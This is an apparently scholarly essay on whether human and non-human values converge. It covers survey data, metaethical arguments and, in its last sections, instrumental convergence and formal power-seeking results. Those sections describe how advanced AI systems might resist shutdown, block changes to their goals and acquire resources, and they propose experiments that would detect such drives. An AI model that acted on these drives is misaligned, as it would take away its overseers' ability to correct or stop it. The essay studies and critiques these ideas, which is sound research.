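Two countries can both become more liberal without becoming more alike. Canada and Hong Kong both had a national income of about $25,000 a person in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. The table shows how two of their values changed over roughly the same period. The first row is an average on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second is the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality for children to learn.

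| Value | Canada | Hong Kong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable | 0.49 to 0.74 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Children should learn responsibility | 53% to 47% | 19% to 52% | 34 points to 5 points |

Both places became more accepting of homosexuality, but the gap between them grew by half because Canada changed faster. Their views on responsibility moved in opposite directions and ended up close together. Convergence in the sense of growing similarity means that the gap shrinks, while Huemer's trend concerns the direction of change.

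The World Values Survey asked 40 questions about values in each of its first seven waves. Between 1981 and 2022, 406,185 people answered the survey in the 76 countries that took part more than once. The standard deviation of countries' average answers, which measures how far apart countries are on a question, tended to grow over time for 27 of the 40 questions. From the first wave to the last, it grew by 141 percent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for the importance of obedience in children. Divorce, suicide and abortion were also among the seven questions on which countries diverged most.

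These questions are mostly about individual freedoms, where a liberal convergence should be easiest to see. Acceptance of these freedoms grew in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed roughly level in Asia and Africa. Some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who thought children should learn obedience fell from 39 to 18 percent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 percent.

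Countries with similar incomes had similar values throughout the period, as the modernisation hypothesis predicts. But richer European countries had values further from the world's median, while in Asia and Africa there was no clear link between wealth and distinctive values. The association between geographic closeness and similar values grew stronger, with its standardised measure rising from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. Neighbours may be learning from each other or facing increasingly similar conditions.

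The divergence also appears among the 18 countries that took part in at least five waves, so it doesn't seem to result from changes in which countries were surveyed. The divergence may have slowed, however. In 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no clear change after that.

Even when a value eventually spreads to all countries, they differ more at first. In 1770 practically every state allowed slavery somewhere in its territory, and by 1850 some had banned it and others hadn't. If we score each country 1 for a ban and 0 for none, the standard deviation starts at 0, rises to 0.5 when half the countries have a ban, and returns to 0 when they all do. A survey of slave laws that stopped in 1850 would have found divergence. Mauritania became the last country to abolish slavery in 1981. The World Values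 Survey began that same year, so it can't measure that convergence.

Forty years of divergence therefore can't refute a prediction about centuries, but it counts against the claim that contact and rising wealth are already making the world's values alike. The recent levelling-off could be a lasting split between regions or the midpoint of a slow convergence. The World Values Survey dates its eighth wave to 2024–2026, and later waves should help show which it is.

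### Good arguments also spread by transmission

Transmission probably explains most of the spread of abolition, and wealth explains part of the more recent change in values. Neither explanation settles whether the values are correct. Huemer argues that a borrowed belief is as reliable as the process that first produced it. His example is that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old, which almost everyone who knows it learned from someone else. That belief came from a process that included measurements that could have come out differently. For slavery, we need some evidence that people accepted the argument against it because it was good and not because powerful people made it.

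British power can't provide that sign, because it also spread illiberal rules. In 1860, while the Royal Navy was hunting slave ships, Britain's government in India adopted a penal code that criminalized sex between men. British officials introduced similar laws in colonies across Asia and Africa, and some of those countries still have them.

People who were free to reject liberal values and had something to lose by accepting them are a more revealing case. The Philadelphia Quakers argued about slavery for almost ninety years before they decided to expel slaveholders, and no government forced them to. Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people in Britain gave up sugar from slave plantations in the early 1790s. These people had heard the conclusion from others but also had a chance to judge it for themselves.

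Their choices suggest that the argument had some force of its own. But most of them were Christians who had accepted since childhood that they should treat others as they would want to be treated, and campaigners could show them that slavery broke this rule. The argument may have worked by showing them what their existing values implied, in which case it might have had no force for someone with different values.

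## Whether ideal reflection would bring different minds together

Campaigners against slavery could appeal to the Golden Rule because most of their listeners already accepted it. Some philosophers think reflection could lead even people who share no such rule to the same values. According to their *convergence thesis*, agents who knew all the relevant facts, had no contradictory preferences and had thought everything through would come to want the same things. If so, shared insight could produce the same values in minds with entirely separate histories. Nobody has ever met these conditions, so the debate is about what would happen if someone did.

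### Smith and Parfit

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith builds the thesis into the meaning of the word "reason." On his account, Anna has a reason to keep a promise if a fully rational version of herself would want her to keep it. That version has no false beliefs, knows everything relevant, and has adjusted her desires until they support each other, much as a scientist looks for one theory to explain many observations. Smith adds that every other fully rational agent would want the same thing for someone in Anna's position. Her tastes are part of her position, so rational agents can differ over whether they like beer as long as they agree that someone who likes it has a reason to order it.

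Smith accepts that this definition is risky, because under it nobody has a reason to do anything if fully rational agents would disagree. He is hopeful that they would agree, because people argue about morality as if there were an answer to find, and some of those arguments have ended in agreement.

Derek Parfit's version, in *On What Matters* (2011), is about beliefs rather than desires. He predicted that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, used the same moral concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He also argued that the same acts are wrong under the best versions of three rival theories. According to the first, we should follow principles that everyone could rationally choose; according to the second, principles that nobody could reasonably reject; and according to the third, the principles with the best results.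 Parfit compared the theories' supporters to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

The agreement among the theories is weaker evidence of independent convergence than it looks, because Parfit revised them before he compared them and their defenders had been reading each other's work for generations. Susan Wolf, in a comment published in *On What Matters*, doubted that they were converging on a single set of principles.

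### A coherent Caligula

In 1999 the philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer, knows all the facts and never contradicts himself. If such a person is possible, full information and consistency don't guarantee agreement on values.

Gibbard was responding to Christine Korsgaard, who argues that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to morality. In outline, her argument is:

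1. When I act, I treat my goal as worth pursuing.
2. It is worth pursuing because I chose it, so I must value my own capacity to choose.
3. Other people have the same capacity.
4. Consistency therefore requires me to value theirs too.

Caligula can accept the first three steps and reject the last. He values his own capacity because it is his, just as Anna can treasure her wedding ring without treasuring everyone else's. Korsgaard replies that reasons, like words, can't be private to one person. But Caligula can understand why his victims want to escape without wanting them to escape.

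Consistency is a real constraint. Gibbard (2007) illustrates this in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* with a puzzle from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. Suppose someone forces you to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun. How much would you pay to remove one bullet if the gun holds only one, and how much if it holds four?

Most people would pay less in the second case, but standard decision theory recommends paying more. With four bullets, your chance of survival is 2/6, the same as if you played one round with three bullets and, if you survived, another with two (3/6 × 4/6 = 2/6). Removing one of the four bullets raises your chance to 3/6, the same as if you emptied the gun before the second round. So you should pay whatever you would pay to remove both bullets from a gun that holds two, which is surely more than you would pay to remove a lone bullet.

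Some decision theorists reject this argument, as Gibbard acknowledges. If it works, consistency can force us to give up a strong intuition, but it doesn't tell us that staying alive is good. A man who wanted to die could meet the same conditions by paying to *add* bullets. Gibbard thinks that judging what we ought to do is much like making a plan, and that "a wide range of possible answers are coherent."

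Realists reply that someone can be irrational without contradicting himself. Parfit's example is a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, even though he will mind the agony as much as anyone when it comes. He has the facts right, but the day of the week seems a ridiculous reason not to care about pain.

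The philosopher Sharon Street has defended the possibility of such a man. Richard Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Street recognises a conflict between the man's earlier and later selves if his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges an operation that he regrets on Tuesday. Reflection might remove that kind of conflict, but Caligula does not have one. His goal is also not arbitrary like an exception for Tuesdays, because "more suffering is better" is just as simple as "less suffering is better."

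A realist can still insist that Caligula fails to see that suffering is bad. But if being fully rational includes seeing this, fully rational agents would agree about suffering by definition, and the thesis would no longer predict what a well-informed and consistent mind would want.

Smith has since tried to derive more from the idea of an agent. He argues that ideal agents must want to preserve their own ability to reason and act, and that this commits them to helping other agents and not interfering with them. David Enoch's objection to earlier arguments of this kind seems to apply here too, since Caligula needn't care whether he counts as an ideal agent. He could be what Enoch calls a "shmagent," who plans and acts as agents do but lacks the desires Smith adds.

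### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Caligula challenges the claim that reflection forces agreement. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, questions whether there is an independent truth for reflection to find. She targets the view that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks about them, now or after reflection.

Street starts from the claim that natural selection had an enormous influence on human values. An animal that took danger as a reason to approach would soon die. People nearly everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a favour is a reason to do one in return. Street also lists opposite judgements, such as that a favour is a reason to harm whoever did it, which are conceivable but which hardly anyone holds. She claims that people inherit basic tendencies, some of which chimpanzees seem to share,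 rather than finished moral opinions, and that they later reflect on these tendencies in language.

Realists then have to say how this influence relates to the truth about value, and Street thinks both possible answers fail:

- *There is no relation.* Our values would then be close to the truth only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the course.
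- *Selection favoured ancestors who could recognise the truth about value.* This is a scientific claim, and it has a simpler rival. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring for children is objectively good.

Street concludes that what an agent has reason to do depends on the agent's own values and what follows from them. Reflection tests some of our values against others, so agents who start with different values can all reason well and still end up with different values. On this view, the bee-like people Darwin imagined would still want to kill their brothers after perfect reflection. Street accepts that a Caligula with coherent values would have reason to torture people, though she doubts that any actual human being is like him.

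Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* defends realism by considering two cases. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, then evolution gave us roughly accurate values by making us seek pleasure and avoid pain, even though it wasn't tracking the truth. If not, then most of our values are mistaken, and a realist should admit it. One weakness of this reply is that we have to use our evolved values to decide which case we are in, but every defence of a basic faculty has a similar problem, since we can't check our eyesight, for example, without using it.

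The other reply is that if Street's argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it should also defeat realism about reasons for belief, since evolution also influenced our sense of what counts as a good reason to *believe* something. Many philosophers find that consequence absurd. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, sets out this common reply. Street has since accepted the consequence, which makes her position consistent. But people who are sure that evidence is a reason for belief regardless of anyone's attitudes will take it as a sign that her argument is wrong.

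These replies show at most that there could be moral truths and that we might know some of them, which leaves open whether an ideally reflective mind with very different starting values would find them too.

### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. He uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. There are a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an agent that wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

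Bostrom gives several independent arguments for this conclusion. If David Hume was right that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, more knowledge won't supply a new final goal. If moral beliefs can motivate on their own, a stronger desire might still outweigh them. An artificial system might also plan very well without forming any moral beliefs. Chess programs illustrate the basic idea, since a programmer can make one play to lose by reversing the sign of the score it gives each position, and it will search the possible moves as thoroughly as before.

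Smith and Parfit could accept all of this, because by "rational" they mean more than skilled at getting what one wants. Bostrom himself says his thesis doesn't depend on there being no moral facts. The thesis counts against the hope that a mind will become good merely by becoming clever. It concerns only what is possible, and leaves open how often intelligent minds have strange goals, which would depend on how those minds came to exist.

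### All humans, all evolved social minds, or all minds

If Caligula is possible, ideal reflection would not bring all possible minds to agree, but it could still bring humans to agree. Humans share ancestors, emotions and many circumstances, so they start with fairly similar values. They would agree after reflection as long as reflection didn't magnify their differences. Such agreement could come entirely from shared origin, and it would give us little reason to expect the same of aliens.

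A claim about all evolved social minds also requires that they faced common selection pressures. Selection might favour the judgements on Street's list wherever animals raise young and depend on partners. But many of those judgements favour the agent's own family, so creatures with the same kind of values can still want incompatible outcomes. Gibbard describes a father on a riverbank after two canoes have capsized, who can save either his daughter or two children of strangers. Every parent on every planet might agree that he may save his daughter, but the parents of the other two would still desperately want him not to.

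For all minds to converge, including designed ones, something in the world would have to lead them to the same values. Forethought mentions two possibilities. The arguments for one moral view might be much better than the arguments for its rivals, or the goodness of some experiences might be part of what they feel like, so that anyone who had them would tend to recognise it. The second possibility would not apply to a mind that has no experiences.

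Many people expect that reflection would lead humans to agree with each other but not with aliens or AIs. In their Forethought essay on convergence, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill find this view less plausible than it seems. They think human preferences are too vague to guide everyone to exactly the same goal, so either something draws all kinds of minds to the same goal, or humans will end up with different goals too. But if rough agreement is enough, shared human nature could produce it, and the view looks reasonable again.

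### Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a well-known proposal in AI safety, depends on convergence among humans. It suggests that a very powerful AI should predict what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they want to be, and then act on that prediction rather than on a list of values written by its makers.

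LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains the idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend who knew this would give him box B, because Fred would have chosen it with the same knowledge. Extrapolating Fred's wishes here only corrects a mistake about how to get what he wants. The proposal also has the AI extrapolate what people would want for its own sake, which is much harder.

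The AI would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and, as LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* puts it, "determine the desires which converge." Yudkowsky wanted it to act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they didn't. He also thought it should take less agreement to stop the AI from doing something than to make it steer the world towards one particular future. The proposal can therefore tolerate some disagreement, but if people's extrapolated wishes agreed on very little, the AI would rarely act.

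Yudkowsky's conditions also include people having "grown up farther together." If the imagined people spend their time together, they will learn from each other, so some of their agreement will come from transmission. This is not a defect in a plan for serving humanity and may well be an advantage, but it means the plan could succeed even if people who reflected separately would never agree.

### Different ways to idealise the same person

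An AI that followed this proposal would need a precise procedure for extrapolating someone's wishes, and different procedures might give different answers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. Should the ideal version of an altruist have read it? She would probably call its effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. Even if her ideal self reads every book ever written, the order might matter, as it does when a chance friendship in someone's twenties changes what they care about for life.

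A mind with full information would be nothing like a human being. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that he can't explain to the original Carlsmith. The original would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass. Each could be right about what he values, and it isn't obvious why the original should defer to the other.

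Letting each person choose how to reflect is a problem because people have conflicting views about how they want to reflect, and some would choose a procedure that kept them ignorant. If we ask instead which procedure their ideal selves would choose, we first have to know how to idealise them. It also doesn't help much if people approve of a procedure after going through it, because someone it had turned into a lover of paperclips would approve of it too.

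If there were an independent truth about values, we could choose the method of reflection most likely to find it. Carlsmith argues in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* that without such a truth, reflection is like making a map with no territory. If the right values are whatever reflection ends with, then a process that ended with a love of bricks would make bricks the right thing to want. Gibbard similarly argues that when we call conditions such as vivid information and a calm frame of mind ideal, we are deciding to trust the judgements people make in them, which is itself a value judgement.

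Different procedures for ideal reflection might still lead to mostly the same values. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to producing helium, but this doesn't show that they would all want the same things.

### Why Moorhouse and MacAskill expect disagreement

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether future people would agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal world. They call such agreement *WAM-convergence*, short for widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. Most people with power would have to reach the correct view of what makes the future good and act on it. They would also need to want what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor doesn't meet this condition if she would carry on unchanged after learning that something else mattered more.

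Moorhouse and MacAskill set the standard this high because their previous essay argued that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible one. On this view, today's agreement is little comfort, because health and wealth are useful for almost any goal and people with different final values can all want them. With more powerful technology, people could pursue their final values directly, and small differences between those values would matter more. Even two agents whose preferences are highly correlated can have very different favourites. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same place are still close after ten metres, whatever direction each takes, but they can be far apart after a hundred miles.

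They consider what would follow if there is an objective moral truth and what would follow if there isn't.

If there is a moral truth, they think people are more likely to agree about it but less likely to act on it, because it would probably seem very strange to most of us. If moral beliefs motivate people automatically, people may avoid learning things that would oblige them to make sacrifices. If moral beliefs don't motivate people automatically, people may learn the truth and ignore it, like someone who believes she ought to give to charity but doesn't.

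*If there isn't*, what is right for each person might depend on what that person would want after reflection. People would then be motivated to do what is right for them, but there would be little reason to expect their views to converge. Even two utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are the happiest and what sort of brain produces them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such open questions "free parameters," which also include how to trade one good against another and how much weight to give intuition over simplicity.

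The more open questions there are, the less likely two people are to agree on all of them. If they have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each question, independent of the others, they will agree on all of ten questions about 35 percent of the time, and on all of fifty about half a percent of the time. This rough calculation exaggerates the problem if one general principle settles many questions at once, and most moral theories try to provide such a principle.

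Better advice and greater wealth might not help much either. Superintelligent AI advisers could correct factual mistakes, but people may choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do now. Very rich people might have money left for altruism after satisfying their own wants, but Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 percent of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5 percent return. Patient people could gradually own more of the world's wealth because they save more, but this applies to egoists as well as altruists.

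### Trade as a substitute for agreement

Moorhouse and MacAskill have more hope for a world in which only some people find the right view and the rest are willing to trade. If most people wanted a pleasant, familiar utopia and a small group wanted as much total happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they wanted.

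Some trades don't require groups to divide resources between them. Suppose two groups each control half the world's resources, and one cares only about bliss and the other only about wisdom. If they live separately, each achieves half of what it could with all the resources. If they can instead build a joint society that is 90 percent as blissful and 90 percent as wise as possible, both do better. Worshippers of two rival gods may be unable to do this, even though their values look more alike, because no act of worship serves both gods. The gains from trade therefore depend on whether the groups' goals are compatible, and similar values can be less compatible than different ones.

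Trade works badly when several groups each want unlimited amounts of the same thing. It also gives people an opportunity to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her. Carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness. Trade also helps only if the right view has at least a few supporters with something to offer, which is less likely if a handful of people hold all the power.

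MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 percent of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent. These figures are at best informed guesses, but they show how far he thinks compromise can make up for disagreement.

### How a believer in convergence could answer

Much of the case against WAM-convergence depends on the claim that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly ideal. If plenty of happy, free and varied lives were enough to make a future nearly ideal, people could reach one without settling dozens of free parameters. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some moral views are this easy to satisfy, but they doubt that we can count on one of them being correct.

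Smith would also object to the kind of motivation they require. He argued in 1994 that good people care directly about their children, their friends and honesty, and that someone who cared about these things only because they were right would be making a fetish of morality. On his view, a good person who becomes convinced that animals matter starts to care about animals, without needing a separate desire to do whatever is best. This makes motivational convergence easier for good people, but not for people who are indifferent to morality.

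The strangeness of the moral truth may be less of an obstacle if people approach it in steps. The reforms Huemer describes came in small steps, and few people in 1700 would have accepted today's views all at once. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the same observation about a Sumerian priest hearing a lecture on online privacy, but they use it to support the opposite conclusion. Yet the priest's distant descendants do care about online privacy. The dispute is over whether gradual change leads towards the truth or merely somewhere else.

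People might also care about agreement itself. Suppose two groups therefore each move a tenth of the way towards the other's position every decade. The gap shrinks by a fifth each decade, so about 11 percent of it is left after a century. This could happen even if there were no moral truth. The groups would approach the midpoint wherever they had started, so their agreement would result from transmission between them and would not be evidence of insight.

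### What could count as evidence

As Gibbard says, what people would think under given conditions is mostly an empirical question. But if nobody has met the conditions, both defenders and critics of convergence can explain away whatever they find. Parfit devoted a chapter to Friedrich Nietzsche, who seemed to reject much of what Parfit believed, and argued that most of the disagreement came from distorting influences or misunderstandings. That may be true, but a defender could say something similar about almost any opponent. Critics can likewise attribute almost any agreement to a shared upbringing.

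Academic philosophers have done the most moral reflection of anyone, and they haven't converged on a moral theory. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, each of the three main approaches to ethics attracted about a third of respondents. This is some evidence that an ordinary career of careful argument isn't enough to produce convergence. It is weaker evidence about what would happen under ideal conditions. Philosophers who disagree about theory also often agree about particular acts.

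Agreement among people of one culture is a weak test for a different reason. Suppose a hundred people from one town spend a month reflecting and all conclude that cruelty to animals is wrong. We would expect this if they had discovered a moral truth, but also if reflection had only brought out what the town taught them as children. Asking a thousand people from the same town would barely help us tell which had happened.

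A better test would use communities that begin with opposite views, such as one where 20 percent approve of revenge and one where 80 percent do. They would reflect without contact and collect their own arguments, since a reading list from the researchers would be a common source. If both ended at 50 percent, reflection might only have made people less certain, but averaging or doubt couldn't easily explain both ending at 5 percent. The result would also be more convincing if the communities that learned the most facts moved the furthest, or if people accepted conclusions that went against their own interests.

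Even then, the agreement might come from sympathy or other feelings that both communities inherited from the same remote ancestors. Experiments on people can therefore support the thesis much more strongly for humans than for all minds. Testing the wider claim requires reflective minds that didn't inherit or learn their starting values from us.

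## Agents with different goals that seek the same means

Safety, money and information help with almost any project, so agents with different goals might all want them. Suppose researchers found minds that owed nothing to human ancestry or culture but wanted these things, as people do. This would look like a striking convergence of values, even if the minds wanted them for purposes that had nothing in common with each other or with ours.

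Something has *final value* for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if the agent wants it because it leads to something else. A train ticket usually has only instrumental value, while good health has both kinds for most people. Agents with unrelated final values can still want the same means. For example, a burglar and an astronomer may both want a moonless night.

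### The chess robot

In the late 2000s the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even AI systems with harmless goals could behave harmfully. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) describes several "drives," tendencies that he says will appear in advanced systems unless designers counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It has a reason to prevent people from turning it off, because then it couldn't play. It also has a reason to acquire extra computers and energy, which would help it play, and no built-in reason to avoid hurting people in the process. Finally, it has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because with a different goal it might give up chess.

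In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom turns this into a general claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping the same final goals, clearer thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources an agent uses. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using more resources to check the count, as long as checking didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

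Bostrom also describes exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust its promises, and people who decide to have a child often expect to start valuing the child's welfare for its own sake. An agent that can copy itself has less reason to protect any one copy.

Instrumental convergence is a form of common pressure, but it leads agents to converge only on means. Under the argument, their ends can differ as much as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows.

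### Two doors and four end states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, the world is a finite set of states, and an agent's actions move it between states. A goal is a reward function, which here gives each state a number. They asked which action would be best for most goals.

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The first leads to a single end state, A. The second leads to a choice of three others, B, C and D. The agent stays forever in the end state it reaches, and we ignore how long it takes to get there, so only the reward for that state matters.

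If we know nothing about the agent's goal, we might draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each end state has a 1/4 chance of having the highest reward. The second door is best whenever the highest reward is at B, C or D, so

P(second door is best) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4

Whatever the shape of the distribution, the probability is n/(n + 1) when there are n end states behind the second door, or 99 percent if there are 99 of them. If A stands for being shut down and the other end states stand for things the agent could do while running, staying on serves most goals better.

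The theorem depends on a symmetry, so it doesn't require random draws. A goal with rewards of 10 for A, 6 for B, 3 for C and 0 for D favours the first door. Swapping the rewards for A and B gives a goal that favours the second door. Every goal that favours the first door has its own partner of this kind, so of all the ways to assign the same four rewards to the four states, at most half can favour the first door. Here there are 24 ways, and A gets the 10 in only six of them, so six goals favour the first door and 18 favour the second. In general, the result holds when the long-run outcomes open to the agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after the other, provided the two sets don't overlap with the remaining outcomes.

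Turner and colleagues define *power* as, roughly, how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 at A and 3/4 in the room behind the second door. They also apply their results to Pac-Man, where losing to a ghost leads to one final screen while survival keeps thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

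The odds also depend on the agent's patience. If the agent cared only about the next state, it would compare A with the room behind the second door and ignore the end states beyond it. Because all the rewards are drawn in the same way, it would then be equally likely to choose either one.

### Objections to the counting

The 18 cases out of 24 give a probability of 3/4 only if all 24 are equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others, since designers try to choose good reward functions, but argue that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

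The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. In the two-door example, dividing A into nine ways of counting sheep would put nine of the twelve end states behind the first door, which would then be best with probability 3/4.

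Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do, including how they will respond to shutdown. A defender could answer that, unlike ways of counting sheep, an agent's real-world options differ in ways that matter to many goals. That seems right, but it depends on an assumption about which goals are likely, which the theorem doesn't justify.

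In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that goals are random and still finds less convergence than Bostrom does. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires, and proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either action in any one-off choice between two.

This is compatible with the result of 3/4, because the second door's advantage comes from Sia being able to choose among B, C and D later. If she can, she compares A with the *best* of the three. If a lottery chooses instead, she compares A with their average, and the odds are even as long as high and low rewards are equally likely.

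Gallow finds that agents with random desires are biased towards actions that leave less to chance, actions that allow more choices later and, in many simple decisions, keeping their present desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, technology or resources. The bias towards having more choices can even favour risking death. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette offers more possible choices, so, other things being equal, agents with random desires will tend to favour it.

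*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the idea that agents have an instrumental reason to keep their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons its goal isn't thereby failing to take the means to it, because it no longer has that goal. But an agent deciding today may care about what happens tomorrow, whether or not its later self would be irrational. In Gallow's example, Sia can keep her desires and later choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her take the first prize. That gives her three possible outcomes, two of which require her to keep her desires. If we draw the outcomes' values independently from the same continuous distribution, she will keep her desires with probability 2/3.

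Even a useful means may not be worth pursuing. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he won't try to become one because he would rather have the time. Similarly, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that a country can want power without wiping out all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about their people.

### Trained agents don't have random goals

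Developers train AI systems for particular tasks rather than choosing their goals at random. Thorstad illustrates why this matters with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He would much rather help, and the fact that someone could prefer to rob her doesn't mean that he could easily have preferred it himself. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of possible goals that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to have one. Training might likewise make willingness to be shut down a normal result rather than a lucky one.

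Later work answers some of these objections. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results from perfect planners to many decision procedures that we can redirect towards different outcomes by changing their settings. This partly answers the objection that real systems don't plan perfectly, but the result is still a count over possible settings. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the result to trained systems only to the extent that they optimise the reward function used in training.

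Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár came closer to answering Thorstad's point in 2023. Many goals can fit an agent's training rewards equally well but assign different rewards in situations it has never met. Krakovna and Kramár assumed that the agent learns one of these goals, and proved under some simplifying assumptions that it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

So the dispute is largely about how far training determines a system's goals. Thorstad thinks a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to acquire a wildly unsuitable goal than a simple program in a maze. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. But its answer is only a report about an imaginary case. To learn how a system would act, we would have to watch what it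 does when it has the opportunity.

Most of these objections target the prediction that AI systems will probably seek enough power to endanger humanity. The problem for research on convergence requires only the much weaker claim that agents with different goals sometimes choose the same useful means. If they do, their shared choices are poor evidence of shared final values.

### Agreement between opponents

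Rosa and Tom run opposing campaigns in a referendum on a dam. Each wants donations, volunteers, accurate polls and good health. On a questionnaire, they rate 40 outcomes as good (+1) or bad (−1), and each rates half of them good. They agree on 38, all of which concern things that would help or harm any campaign, and disagree on the other two, "the dam is built" and "the dam is never built." The Pearson correlation between their answers is (38 − 2)/40, or 0.9, even though they are working to defeat each other.

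Subtracting the normative profile would make the disagreement over the dam easier to see. But the wording of a question can also hide a conflict. "I receive a large donation" is good for both of them, but they want incompatible things if there is only one donor. Francis I of France supposedly joked that he and his rival Charles V agreed completely, because they both wanted Milan.

Useful means can also become ends. As Bostrom notes, people often seem to value their own survival for its own sake, and natural selection could explain why. Training can have a similar effect, as in an experiment Thorstad describes, where an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. If many separate lineages or systems found the same means useful, they could come to share a final value, which would be a real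 convergence of values.

### Taking away the usefulness

We can test whether an agent wants something as a means or as an end by making the thing useless and seeing whether the agent still wants it. For example, we could settle the referendum permanently and then offer Rosa and Tom more campaign money that they can't spend on anything else. If they lose interest, the money was only a means. They will still disagree about the dam. The table gives other versions of the test.

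| What the agent seeks | How to make it useless | Evidence of final value |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Provide far more keys than chests | It collects keys it can't use |
| Information | Offer facts that can't affect any of its decisions | It pays to learn them |
| Survival | Arrange for an equally capable successor with the same goals | It gives up something it values to avoid shutdown |

The information test follows from a standard result in decision theory, which Bostrom mentions, that information has no instrumental value if it will never affect a decision. An agent that uses resources to get such information anyway seems to value knowledge for its own sake, though it may just doubt that the information is useless.

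The survival test is harder to set up. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* suggests that if two AIs had the same goal, the less capable one might destroy itself to let the other take over. But Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that a system will usually be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of its copies'. So it might resist shutdown for purely instrumental reasons. A researcher could vary how much evidence the system has that its successor is reliable. If survival is only a means, resistance should weaken as that evidence improves.

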